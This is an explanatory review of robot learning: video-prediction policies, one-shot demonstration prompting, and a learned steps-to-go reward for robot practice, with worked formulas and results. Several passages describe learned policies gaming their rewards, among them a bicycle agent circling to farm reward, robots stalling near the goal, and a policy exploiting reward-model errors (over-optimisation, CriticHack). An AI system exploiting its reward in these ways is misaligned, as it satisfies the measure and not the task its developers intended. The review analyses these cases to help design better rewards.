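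The "unseen" tasks also vary in how new they are. Ye and colleagues define a task as a motion combined with a type of object, so folding socks counts as new for a robot that has folded shirts. Some of their unseen AgiBot tasks, such as untying shoelaces and shaking hands, look like new motions. Others, such as stacking cubes and folding a map, resemble the familiar tasks of stacking bowls and folding shorts. DreamZero did very well at taking a hat off a mannequin, with 85.7 per cent progress, but that motion is close to picking something up. The 39.5 per cent therefore combines behavioural generalisation with old motions applied to new objects.

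Ye and colleagues attribute most of DreamZero's failures to the generated video and few to the conversion of video into commands. When told to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard, the robot picked up the marker and passed it to its other hand, as the video had shown. In another trial, the video showed the arm picking up the bread before opening the oven, and the arm got stuck at the oven door with the bread in its gripper. If they are right, a better video model should improve the robot's performance, and their comparison of model sizes is consistent with this. On easy pick-and-place tasks, a 14-billion-parameter DreamZero made 50 per cent progress and a 5-billion-parameter one made 21 per cent. The smaller model was more likely to generate video of physically impossible events.

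It is less certain how much of the gain comes from web video. VLAs that started from vision-language weights alone and trained on the same robot data as DreamZero made less than 1 per cent progress on AgiBot's unseen tasks, far less than DreamZero did. But DreamZero also learns to predict every frame of the robot recordings, which gives it far more to learn from each hour than the commands alone. Ye and colleagues varied the model's size, data and architecture, but they did not train a version without the web video, which would have separated the two explanations.

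Even with video prediction, DreamZero's memory covers only about six seconds, and like other cloned policies, it has difficulty with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key. A video of somebody lifting a box also does not show how heavy the box is. Du told John that his own team had tested mostly in fairly static scenes, and that weight and changing conditions remained to be explored.

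### Thirty minutes on a new robot

If a video model can already predict how a task should look, adapting it to a new robot may require only enough data to learn that robot's controls. Ye and colleagues tested this with YAM, another two-armed robot. They continued training the AgiBot model on 55 YAM recordings covering 11 tasks, about 30 minutes in all. The robot then followed instructions involving objects that were not in those recordings, including pumpkins, teddy bears and cup noodles.

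The result is encouraging but narrow. The paper gives no success rate for it, and the tests were variations on picking things up and putting them down. Both robots have two arms and simple parallel grippers, so their predicted videos look much alike. The tests involved a new robot body and new objects, but no new motion.

Video can also help without any record of the commands, and filming a person is much easier than steering a robot through the same task. In a separate experiment, the researchers added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unseen tasks, filmed from the person's viewpoint. AgiBot's average progress rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent. Twenty minutes of YAM video raised it to 55.4 per cent. The standard errors are between 8 and 10 points, so the gains are fairly uncertain, and the tasks were no longer zero-shot once the model had been given video of them.

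The 30-minute result led members of the DreamZero team to found a company, Dream Labs. *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces the company's first model, Dream-1, which it released in October 2026 as a paid online service. The company reports that Dream-1 can control many two-armed robots with parallel grippers without any data from them. Its clips show robots folding shirts, hanging a mug on a hook and putting a straw into a bottle, at the company's own site and at 12 partners' sites. One robot is the PR2, a research machine released 18 years earlier. Dream Labs chose which clips to publish and labels the simulated ones "picked rollouts", so the clips show that the robots have done these tasks at least once, but not how often they fail.

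Dream-1 partly avoids the problem of different bodies by using an output that two-armed robots have in common. According to *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (吕, 2026), the model outputs where each gripper should go and whether it should open or close, and the robot's own software works out the joint angles. A long arm and a short arm can therefore follow the same output. However, the model does not plan the path of the whole arm, so an elbow can hit a cupboard, or the requested position can lie beyond what a joint allows. 吕 lists obstacles, joint limits and very different arm geometry as likely causes of failure. The model does not cover walking, dexterous hands or whole-body control. In the company's own evaluation, it scored an average of 59 per cent per task, and the company offers fine-tuning on a customer's demonstrations where the zero-shot version is not good enough.

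### One demonstration as a prompt

A demonstration can show a motion directly and settle details that an instruction leaves open. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) gives the example of putting away groceries, where the instruction does not specify where the milk goes or which way the labels face. A single recording shows both, but ordinary imitation learning needs far more than one recording for training.

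Generalist AI, a robotics company, reported a way round this in August 2026. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that takes the demonstration as part of its input, much as a language model can be given an example question and answer before the real question. The procedure has four steps:

1. A person performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers that record video and movements. This takes between 3 and 12 seconds.
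2. The recording goes into the model's context, the 30-second window of past experience from which it predicts.
3. Live observations from the robot fill the rest of the window. An eight-second demonstration leaves 22 seconds for them, and the oldest drop out as new ones arrive.
4. The model predicts what movement comes next, as it did throughout training, and the robot carries it out.

No weight in the network changes. Over ten short tasks, which included opening zips, unscrewing jars and taking money out of a wallet, average success was 59 per cent. Generalist AI also trained the model on five minutes of demonstrations per task, about 50 recordings, for ten gradient steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. Average success rose to 83 per cent. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps for a new task. On one task, a single step on one minute of data gave 66.5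 per cent success.

The window can hold two demonstrations at once. Given one recording of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and added the repositioning in between, which neither recording contained. In some cases, the robot could also reproduce a task that a person had performed with bare hands in front of its cameras.

These averages measure how quickly the model can be trained to do a task, and are weaker evidence that the tasks were new to it. Generalist AI did not deliberately include the ten tasks in the pretraining data, but it also chose them without regard to what the data already contained, and the data come from homes, warehouses and factories, where people open jars every day. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15 per cent. The company takes this as a sign that training rearranged existing knowledge, and compares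 it to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If so, a demonstration may do little to teach the model a skill it lacks altogether.

It is unclear why a prompt works at all. The model was trained on continuous stretches of activity, never on a recording of one scene followed abruptly by another, and neither its design nor its training objective targeted learning from examples. Generalist AI offers two possible explanations, but no experiment to support either. The first is that physical activity, like language, is "bursty", meaning that something rare overall tends to occur several times close together. The second is that work is repetitive. A packer who has just folded one carton will probably fold the next in the same way, so a model can predict movements better by copying those from a few seconds earlier. It might then copy a demonstration in its context as it would the folding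 of the previous carton.

Paxton also reviews other systems, including Skild's S1 and the academic Behavior Prompting Policy, and concludes that developers often have to train robot models specifically to use a demonstration as a prompt. If GEN-1.5 acquired this ability from scale alone, it is an exception that other groups have not yet matched.

### A banana for a brush

The strongest evidence of new behaviour came from a lightly fine-tuned version of GEN-1.5 rather than from a one-shot prompt. Generalist AI fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl, then gave the robot other objects. When given a banana, the robot used it to sweep the block with almost the same motion as with a brush.

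With a dustpan, the robot got the block onto the pan, lifted the pan and tipped the block into the bowl. This sequence of contacts appeared nowhere in the brush demonstrations, and no verbal instruction suggested it. In another test, the demonstrations only showed a block going into an open bowl. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot removed it before putting the block in, and sometimes put the paper back. The company finds that such improvisation becomes more common with fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because the model stays closer to the wide range of behaviour in its pretraining.

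Whether the dustpan trick was new depends on whether the pretraining data contained anything like it. Generalist AI searched the descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes for activities similar to the task and published the closest matches, which bear little resemblance to it. This is more than most companies report. But a search by language can miss a motion that the descriptions leave out, a problem Physical Intelligence also had with its air fryer. Generalist AI therefore claims only that the trick was new to the best of its knowledge.

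### A prompt recorded in simulation

The demonstration can come from a simulator. Generalist AI recorded some demonstrations entirely in simulation, put them in the model's context and had the real robot perform the task. The robot did so with either hand, and with objects whose sizes and positions differed from those in the demonstration. The pretraining data contained no simulated images or physics.

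In the usual transfer between simulation and reality, a policy practises a task in a simulator and then runs on a robot. GEN-1.5, by contrast, had not trained on the task in either setting. The simulated recording only had to show what to do, while the model had learned about friction, contact and real camera images from physical data. Errors in the simulator's physics may therefore matter less, since the robot does not have to rely on movements tuned to them. Generalist AI reports that the method works for a subset of tasks and gives no separate success rate.

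### Web knowledge or physical experience

Researchers disagree about what these results imply for pretraining. Du and Ye and colleagues use web video as a source of physical knowledge. Embo (2026), a company that launched in November, plans to pretrain on internet video and then let its model practise in imagined scenes, because it argues that demonstrations can never cover every situation. It has not published results. Generalist AI, by contrast, built its models "from the ground up on physical experience". Its robot improvised with a banana and a dustpan, which suggests that enough physical data can produce similar flexibility without web knowledge.

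The best recent evidence that web knowledge helps robots comes from general-purpose models not built for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 take the first two places in a November ranking of robot policies across many benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture (Playground, *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), call the success of such models perhaps the most surprising development in the field. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra by having it control a physical two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The Chinese outlet 量子位 reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The model succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model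 had managed in 143 previous valid attempts.

Those results count against the view that a model needs video or robot data to handle unfamiliar motions. They do not show that words are enough, since these models also take images and may succeed in another way. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, links the ability to GPT-6 Astra's improved spatial reasoning, already visible in the 3D models it built on a computer. An OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and it produced an impressive picture after five iterations. A model that can reason about space and correct its mistakes may be able to work out a motion it has never seen.

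XDOF's 41.2 per cent and GEN-1.5's 59 per cent don't show how much web pretraining helps, because they come from different robots and tasks, and GEN-1.5 had a demonstration to follow. A fair test would train two copies of one network on the same physical data, one starting from web-pretrained weights and the other from random ones. RT-2 made this comparison with a relatively small robot dataset and found that pretraining made a large difference under unfamiliar conditions. Generalist AI has reported no such comparison at its own scale, where web pretraining might add much less.

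## Turning predicted time to completion into a reward

Pretrained policies often get partway through an unfamiliar task, or finish it only on some attempts. Practice could make them more reliable, but it requires a score for each attempt. The cloning loss cannot provide one, because nobody has recorded demonstrations of the task. Ghasemipour and colleagues take the score from a prediction of how many more time steps the robot needs to finish, and count a movement as helpful if that number drops afterward.

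### Why hand-written rewards do not scale

The simplest reward subtracts one point for every step until the robot reaches the goal. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that this gives the robot no guidance until it has reached the goal at least once, which may never happen by chance. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards, such as one for reducing the straight-line distance between a block and its target. This requires measuring the block's position, and the straight line may run through an obstacle.

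Intermediate rewards can also leave loopholes. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a program learning to ride a bicycle to a destination. The program earned a reward for riding towards the destination and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles.

An engineer can patch one such rule after watching what goes wrong, but LanguageTable's simulated dataset contains 78,623 different instructions. The robot might have to push a cube between two stars or form a circle from a group of blocks, and each task needs its own definition of "closer" and "done". Language models can write reward code, but Ghasemipour and colleagues doubt that this helps much on physical robots, because each draft of the code still needs a round of training and its own sensors, and somebody has to tell the language model whether the policy succeeded.

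### Learning to predict the time left

The time left can be calculated from any recording without manual labelling. If a demonstration reaches its goal at step 40, the image at step 25 was 15 steps away from it. In 2019, Hartikainen and colleagues trained a network to predict the number of steps between two states of the same episode and used the negative of that distance as the reward. They alternated between letting the robot practise and retraining the network on its latest attempts. A robot hand with nine joints learned to turn a valve 180 degrees from camera images in eight hours. A person guided it only by choosing ten times among pictures of recent outcomes.

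Ghasemipour and colleagues apply the idea to demonstrations and a pretrained vision-language model, PaLI, with three billion parameters. They train it with two losses at once. One is the cloning loss. The other is

L_steps(θ) = −E [ log p_θ(t′ − t | o_t, g) ]

where o_t is the observation at step t, g is a goal that the recording reaches at a later step t′, and p_θ is the probability the network gives to the correct number of steps. The text prompt tells the network whether to output an action or a number of steps. As with actions, the number is a token. For the pushing board, 50 tokens cover the range from 0 to 100 steps, so each stands for about two steps. The demonstrations do not have to be efficient, and any later outcome in a recording can serve as the goal.

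The network outputs a probability for each possible number of steps k, and the reward uses the average:

d(o, g) = Σ k · p_θ(k | o, g)

In any single recording, the true number of steps remaining falls by one at every step, even while the robot is dropping something. The prediction can still jump, because the network learns an average over many recordings. Suppose 100 recordings contain a moment when the peg is at the mouth of the socket. In 95 of them the robot finishes four steps later, and in the other five it drops the peg and takes 40 steps, so the average is 5.8. Just after a drop, only the five slow recordings resemble the current situation, and they have 39 steps left, so the prediction jumps from 5.8 to 39. The network can learn this only if the data contain drops followed by recoveries.

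Runs of the simulated peg task show what the network can detect. In one, the gripper let go of the peg too early, and the predicted distribution changed from one narrow peak to several, covering outcomes from a quick recovery to a long one. In another, the socket began to slip out of the left gripper. The slip was barely visible in one of the four camera views, yet the predicted distribution widened immediately. In a third, the robot picked up the peg at an angle that made insertion impossible, and d stayed high. When the robot dropped the peg, d fell, because the robot could now pick it up properly. A hand-written bonus for holding the peg would have rewarded the bad grasp and counted the drop as a setback.

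Because d is an average, it doesn't reflect risk. If the robot is equally likely to finish in 4 or 46 steps from one position, and always takes 25 from another, the two positions have the same d. Ghasemipour and colleagues leave measures that distinguish them to future work.

### The reward and the practice loop

The reward for a movement is the drop in the prediction:

r_t = d(o_t, g) − d(o_{t+1}, g)

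At the demonstrators' own pace, the prediction falls by about one per step, so the reward is about +1. Faster progress earns more, standing still earns nothing, and a setback costs points. The same prediction serves as a success detector. An episode counts as successful when

d(o, g) ≤ s

where s is a very small number of steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this rule much more reliable than training the network to answer a separate yes-or-no question about success. Episodes need to end at success because the robot would otherwise fill much of its data with images of itself resting beside a finished task.

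Both formulas use a frozen copy of the network from the first stage. Updating the policy changes its weights, which could also change its predictions of time, so the separate copy keeps the scale fixed. One round of practice then goes as follows:

1. The system picks an instruction and runs the current policy until the success rule is met, the time limit passes or a person stops the episode.
2. The frozen copy predicts the steps-to-go for each image, and the differences between successive predictions give the rewards.
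3. For every action, the system computes the return R_t from that step onward, with γ = 0.9.
4. Once it has enough examples for 16 batches of 64, the system updates the policy 16 times, throws the examples away and starts again.

The updates use REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement-learning algorithms. Its loss for one action is

−c · R_t · log π_θ(a_t | o_t, g)

with c = 0.05. This is the cloning loss applied to the robot's own actions and weighted by how things turned out. A positive weight makes the action more probable, and a negative weight makes it less probable.

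In an example episode fragment, the five predictions are 20, 18, 15, 19 and 14, and the robot drops the object just before the fourth.

| Action | Prediction before and after | Reward | Return | Weight (0.05 × return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 → 18 | +2 | 5.105 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 18 → 15 | +3 | 3.45 | 0.17 |
| 3 (the drop) | 15 → 19 | −4 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 19 → 14 | +5 | 5.00 | 0.25 |

The first return is 2 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.81 × 4 + 0.729 × 5 = 5.105. The third action has a slightly positive weight even though it caused the drop, because its return also includes the quick recovery that followed. REINFORCE cannot separate the drop from the recovery within one episode. Over many episodes, actions that keep hold of the object in that situation have larger weights on average, so they gradually become more probable than the one that drops it.

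The factor c keeps the weights in a convenient range. If every step brought the robot two steps closer, the return over a long episode would approach 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and multiplying by 0.05 gives 1. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose the value by this rough argument and did not tune it carefully. In simulation, however, they found that a small factor mattered a lot for stable training. They also used each batch of experience only once, because algorithms that reuse old attempts need less robot time but can become unstable with large networks.

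### What the reward favours

The reward has a second interpretation, which explains what kind of policy it produces. Imagine a different reward of −1 for every step before the goal and 0 once the robot reaches it, without a discount. If the demonstrators took over from observation o, they would collect −1 for each remaining step. The value of o under the demonstrators' policy, written V, is therefore minus the expected number of steps:

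V(o) = −d(o, g)

This assumes that the network's predictions are accurate and that the demonstrators always get there in the end. Substituting V into the reward, then adding and subtracting γV(o_{t+1}), gives

r_t = V(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t) = (1 − γ)·V(o_{t+1}) + [ γ·V(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t) ]

For the first action in the example, V rises from −20 to −18. The first term is 0.1 × (−18) = −1.8, the bracketed term is −16.2 + 20 = 3.8, and they add up to the reward of 2.

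The bracket is an example of *potential-based shaping*. A potential assigns a number to each state, and the shaping reward is γ times the next state's potential minus the current state's. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding such a term leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas other additions may change it unless more is known about the task. With this kind of shaping, the bicycle program would have lost points for riding away and would have gained nothing by circling.

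The remaining *core reward*, (1 − γ)·V(o_{t+1}), therefore determines which policy is best. It equals −0.1 times the predicted distance, one tenth of the reward Hartikainen and colleagues used. The shaping term makes learning easier by rewarding progress immediately. Hartikainen and colleagues kept retraining the network on the current policy's attempts, so it measured distance by how long that policy would take, while the frozen copy always measures it by how long the demonstrators would take.

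Neither term includes a separate reward for finishing. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robo-Dopamine* that when future rewards are discounted, rewarding the plain difference in predicted progress in this way encourages a robot to reach a promising state and stay there. Suppose the robot is three predicted steps from the end, and its final push works 70% of the time but otherwise drops the object, which puts the robot back to 20 predicted steps from the end. Success gives a reward of 3. A drop gives a reward of −17, and recovering at the demonstrators' pace adds back about 7.5 after discounting. The push loses about 0.75 on average, so the robot does better by holding still. If the robot were rewarded only for completing the task, trying would always be better.

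Tan and colleagues add a reward of 1 for completion and use the properly discounted shaping term for the rest. In their tests on three physical tasks, average success was 85.0 per cent with this version and 41.3 per cent without the correction, because the uncorrected reward led robots to stall in states that were nearly good enough. Ghasemipour and colleagues do not report such stalling, and their robots' success rates rose substantially with practice. The incentive to wait should be weak when the final movement is fairly safe, as pushing a block the last centimetre usually is.

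### Episodes that run out of time

Adding up the discounted rewards of a whole episode makes most of the shaping terms cancel. If the last action is at step T, what remains is

R_t = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(i−t) V(o_{i+1}) − V(o_t) + γ^(T−t+1) V(o_{T+1})

with the sum running from i = t to T. The term −V(o_t) is a *baseline*. It adjusts the return for how far from the goal the robot was when it acted, so that an action isn't marked down merely because it came early in a long task. This makes the updates less noisy, and many algorithms train a second network to get the same benefit.

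Ghasemipour and colleagues leave out the last term when they simplify the return. This makes almost no difference after a success, because V is then close to 0, but the term can be large when the time limit passes or a person stops the episode. For the first action of the example, the three terms are −5.71, +20 and −9.19, which add up to the correct return of 5.105. Without the last term, the formula gives 14.29. The omission affects only their analysis, because the training program adds up the rewards directly.

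*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this leftover term can change which policy is best. In one example, a final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With almost any ordinary discount, shaping makes the second state look better. Stopping episodes after a fixed time creates the same problem, because any state can then be the last one. Grześ solves this by setting the potential of the last state to zero.

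Among newer robot methods, *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sets the potential of terminal states to zero and gives a separate reward for completing the task. *AtomicRL* (2026) instead sets the whole shaping reward to zero on the last transition, even when the episode times out. Grześ had considered and rejected that version because a misleading difference in potential one step earlier can cause the same problem.

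For steps-to-go, the leftover term is probably useful. It equals the core reward that the robot would collect by staying in its final state forever, since (1 − γ)(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) = γⁿ. An attempt that ends 14 steps from completion therefore scores as if the robot had stayed there forever. Core rewards are never positive, so without this term, stopping an episode early would avoid further negative rewards and make the attempt score better than it should. Discounting also shrinks the term for earlier actions, and its weight is 0.12 for an action 20 steps before the end.

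### The pull towards the demonstrators

The core reward is highest in states from which the demonstrators would soon have finished, so practice moves the policy towards situations they handled well. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe this as implicit regularisation, meaning that it limits how far training can move the policy. A more common method is to penalise the policy explicitly when its action probabilities differ from those of the original policy. The steps-to-go reward favours certain states instead of penalising changes in the actions.

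This probably helps stability, because the policy tends to stay in states that resemble the demonstrations, where the reward is most accurate. It also allows the policy to become faster than the demonstrators. In a small test, Ghasemipour and colleagues used demonstrations in which a controller always moved a point to a target through five unnecessary waypoints. The cloned policy copied the detours, but after practice with the steps-to-go reward, it took close to the shortest route.

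The discount creates much of the pressure to be quick. A robot that covers 20 predicted steps in ten moves has a return of about 13.0, compared with 8.8 if it takes 20 moves. Without a discount, both returns would be 20, because the rewards would add up to the first prediction minus the last.

The same preference can give a faster strategy a lower return. Suppose the demonstrators would need 20 steps to push a block to its target. The robot could finish in 16 by first moving to the far side of the block, but the demonstrators were clumsy on that side and needed 30 steps from there. The first move loses 10 points, and the remaining 15 earn 2 each. After discounting, the return is about 4.3, compared with 8.8 for the demonstrators' slower route. If the robot could finish in five steps after changing sides, its return would be about 12.1, higher than that of the demonstrators' route. The reward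 thus allows behaviour the demonstrators never showed, but a strategy that begins by moving to a position they handled badly has to be much faster to earn a higher return.

### Where the reward fails

Ghasemipour and colleagues identify failure states missing from the training data as a key difficulty. Their peg datasets contain only successful episodes, with a time limit long enough for the robot to recover from mistakes. The data therefore include dropped pegs that the robot picked up again, but no pegs that rolled out of reach. When a peg is out of reach, the true time to completion is infinite, but the network can output at most 300, and it may output much less if the image resembles a recoverable drop.

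Hartikainen and colleagues had noticed a related problem with distances learned only from runs that reach the goal. In their example, a risky route takes two steps when it works and otherwise leads to a dead end, while a safe route always takes three. Even if the risky route works only once in a hundred attempts, its learned distance is two, because the average excludes failures. Their reward adds up distances over the whole episode, which discourages the risky route, but only if the dead end has a large predicted distance.

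One remedy is to train on failures as well. In *π∗0.6*, a Physical Intelligence paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) also predict the number of steps left, but subtract a large constant when an episode fails. They cite the steps-to-go method as earlier work. Their network learns from the robot's own attempts, which people label as successes or failures. Nie and colleagues add finer labels that mark where a robot stalled, lost progress or recovered, but need not specify how much progress remained. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for their own method, using labelled robot attempts or broader data. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that the field needs more recordings of bad behaviour, because developers often filter them out of robot datasets.

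The learned reward also fails when the camera images don't show whether the task is complete, which is why the peg task needed a bonus based on the simulator's exact state. More training on the same images could not have supplied the missing information. Low resolution probably contributed, since each of the four views reached the network at only about 100 by 100 pixels. A physical robot would instead need a force sensor, a better-placed camera or some other measurement, which brings back part of the engineering that the learned reward was meant to avoid.

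Ghasemipour and colleagues observed that success rates can peak and then fall as training continues, even though the policy is still optimising the same reward. They call this over-optimisation and have not established its cause. One plausible explanation is that continued training leads the policy to states where the frozen network's errors raise the reward. The success rule uses the same predictions, so an image with a mistakenly low d would both produce a high reward and end the episode as a success.

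In simulation, the researchers stopped training when success rates appeared to level off, and they suggest better stopping rules or a restraint that adapts during training. A stopping rule needs a measure of success that does not come from the reward model, and even that measure may miss some of the damage. For example, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a drawer-opening policy against a different learned reward, and the robot opened both the correct drawer and the wrong one more often.

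## Practising with an object the demonstrations never showed

Ghasemipour and colleagues first tested the steps-to-go reward on tasks from the demonstrations, pushing blocks around a table and, in simulation, fitting a peg into a socket. These tasks measure how much practice improves performance when the reward model was trained on similar situations. The researchers then replaced the blocks with a banana, which appears nowhere in the robot data, to test whether the reward still works in unfamiliar situations.

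### Pushing blocks and inserting a peg

For block pushing, the robots practised instructions that name two blocks, such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". These make up nearly half of the instructions in both the physical and simulated LanguageTable datasets. The researchers trained starting policies on different shares of each dataset to compare the effect of practice with that of extra demonstrations.

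On the physical board, policies cloned from 20 and from 80 per cent of the demonstrations both succeeded in about 62 to 63 per cent of attempts, so quadrupling the data made almost no difference. Practice raised both to about 87 to 88 per cent. The extra episodes amounted to about 3 per cent of the block-to-block episodes in the full dataset.

The researchers ran this experiment three times, with three or four robots practising side by side for about 20 hours over five days. One person watched all the robots, put back blocks that fell off the table, and reshuffled any board that had gone three to five minutes without a reshuffle, but never told the system whether an attempt had succeeded. Recording demonstrations, by contrast, takes one person per robot throughout.

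In simulation, the researchers repeated the practice three times for each of three dataset sizes. Success rates rose by a factor of at least 1.5 at every size. The policy cloned from a tenth of the demonstrations improved from 45 to 75 per cent, whereas cloning from eight times as many demonstrations reached only 60 per cent. The practice episodes came to about 1 per cent of the roughly 85,000 in the full block-to-block set, or around 850 attempts.

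The drift problem in imitation learning probably explains part of this difference. More demonstrations mostly add data from situations that people get into, while practice adds data from situations the policy gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes. Practice also trains the policy on an estimate of progress, which the cloning loss does not include.

The simulated peg task is harder because the policy has to output 70 numbers at a time, five steps of 14 joint and gripper commands. People recorded 800 demonstrations, and a small separate policy trained on them generated datasets of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 successful episodes. A policy that cloned 5,000 episodes and then practised for 2,500 did better than one that cloned 10,000 and about as well as one that cloned 15,000.

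This result is weaker evidence for the learned reward, because the simulator added a bonus whenever the peg reached the end of the socket. The researchers also 3D-printed the peg and socket and collected demonstrations on physical arms, where the cloned policy had a reasonable success rate. The project ended before they could complete a practice run on the arms.

### Pretraining and the quality of the reward

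PaLI, the vision-language model behind both the policy and the reward, went through two stages of pretraining. Its developers first trained a vision network and a language network separately, then trained the combined network on images with text. To find out how much this matters for the reward, Ghasemipour and colleagues compared three reward models with the same architecture:

- the full PaLI model
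- a version that started from the separately pretrained parts, without the joint training
- a version that started from random weights

All three learned to predict steps-to-go from the same demonstrations. The policy always started from the full PaLI model, because policies cloned from the other two versions performed far worse even after very long training. The comparison therefore measures only what pretraining adds to the reward.

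The full model's reward produced the best policies, followed by the separately pretrained version's. The full model led to better policies with 20 per cent of the demonstrations than the separately pretrained version did with 80 per cent. Results with the random-weight version varied widely between runs, and its reward brought hardly any improvement with small datasets.

To score progress towards "the red pentagon", a network has to connect those words to one shape in the image, and joint training on images and text teaches that kind of connection. This may be why separate training on images and words was not enough. The ablation shows that pretraining improves the reward learned from limited data. But it used simulated block pushing, where the demonstrations contain every object, so it gives little evidence of how far that reward extends to an object missing from the robot data.

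### The banana

For the new task, the researchers cleared the blocks from two physical stations and put a single artificial banana on each. They instructed the robot to push the banana to one of nine places, such as the top left or the centre of the table. No episode in the robot dataset contains a banana or a board without blocks. The policy, the reward and the success detector therefore had to rely on what PaLI had learned about bananas before it was trained on any robot data.

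Before practising, the robot succeeded in about 63 per cent of attempts. Its main difficulty was that the banana tended to spin on the spot. A push slides an object without turning it if the line of the push passes through the object's centre, and the further the line is from the centre, the more the object turns. A sideways push halfway between a banana's middle and its tip misses the centre by several centimetres, which is further than a push on a compact block can miss.

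After about eight hours of practice, the success rate had risen to about 85 per cent. The robot had learned to push the banana at the middle or the tips and avoid the parts in between. A push across the middle passes through the centre, and a push on a tip along the banana's length roughly does too.

The reward model only has to find the banana in the image and estimate how far it is from the named place, which pretraining could teach it to do. The robot found the right contact points by trial and error. A push that spins the banana in place brings it no closer to the target and gets almost no reward, so practice gradually favours pushes that move it closer.

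### How new was the task?

The new contact points count as behavioural generalisation, but they only refine how the robot pushes. The robot used the same tool and two-dimensional actions as before, with nothing to grasp and no new sequence of steps. The datasets already included instructions to move an object to a place, such as "move the blue crescent to the center of the board". Results from one object are also weak evidence of how the method would cope with a ball or a piece of cloth.

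The robot had also done about 20 hours of closely related practice before its eight hours with the banana. Its policy came from the 80 per cent block-pushing experiment, where this practice had raised its success rate on blocks to about 87 to 88 per cent. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that the practice also improved the robot's performance on instructions it had not practised, including moving blocks to places. Compared with the result on blocks, success fell by roughly 25 percentage points with the switch to a banana, and practice recovered most of the loss. The comparison is loose because the block instructions named another block as the target.

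When banana practice began, the robot already succeeded 63 per cent of the time by carrying over an old skill. Practice added another 22 points, bringing the final success rate to 85 per cent.

The banana experiment includes no comparison with other methods, so it does not establish the abstract's claim that learning such skills is something "current methods cannot achieve". Fifty banana demonstrations, or a person pressing a button after each success, might have produced a similar gain. The paper also reports no banana run with the weaker reward models, so the role of joint pretraining in this task can only be inferred from the block experiments.

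In the experiment, a reward model scored progress with an object missing from all its robot data, accurately enough for a physical robot to improve. Nobody had to write a reward for bananas or label the attempts. It remains unclear whether the same procedure could teach a robot to unscrew a lid after demonstrations of lifting jars, since the robot would need motions that pushing or lifting never produces.

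The researchers finished the project in April 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2025. By then the lead author had moved to Generalist AI, the company whose robot later used a banana as a brush.

### Practice on physical robots since then

Several groups have since trained pretrained policies further through practice on physical robots. Amin and colleagues had π\*0.6 practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a learned reward to have robots practise variations that the demonstrations did not cover. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) let a robot choose its next task based on what the last attempt had left on the table. The projects differ in how new the tasks were and how much work people still did.

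| Project | Demonstrations of the practised task | Source of the reward | Who reset the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghasemipour and colleagues, blocks | Yes | Predicted steps-to-go | One person for three or four robots |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues, banana | None with a banana | Predicted steps-to-go | One person for two robots |
| Amin and colleagues, π\*0.6 | Yes, for every task | People's success labels, which a network turns into scores for each action | People |
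| Zhang and colleagues, ReWiND | For two of five tasks | Predicted progress, plus a person's signal of success | A person |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes, 50 for each of eight tasks | A general vision-language model | Usually nobody; a person in 30 of 456 episodes |

π\*0.6 produces its movements by flow matching, which gives no convenient formula for the probability of an action, so REINFORCE is hard to apply. Amin and colleagues instead label the actions. Their value network predicts how many steps remain. If it predicts 100 at some moment and 40 after another 50 steps, the robot has saved 10 steps compared with the prediction. This difference is the *advantage* of the action. Training puts the words "Advantage: positive" in the prompt when the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns from good and bad attempts alike, and at run time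 the prompt asks for the positive kind.

On familiar tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for making espresso and folding a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failures. In a narrower test, the researchers laid out a T-shirt so that the starting policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without new demonstrations or corrections, the policy folded it correctly 97 per cent of the time.

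Each of these tasks began with its own demonstrations. In some practice episodes, an expert also watched and could take over to correct large mistakes or help the robot past problems it was not solving by exploration. Amin and colleagues describe the robot's exploration as largely greedy, meaning that it mostly takes the actions it already estimates to be best and relies on random variation to try anything else.

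Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) restricts practice to the hardest part of a task, such as the last millimetres of plugging in an Ethernet cable. The large policy stays fixed and passes a compact summary of its inputs to a small network, which learns to adjust the large policy's movements. After practice, half of the robot's Ethernet insertions were faster than any demonstration in the dataset. The median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for people steering the robot.

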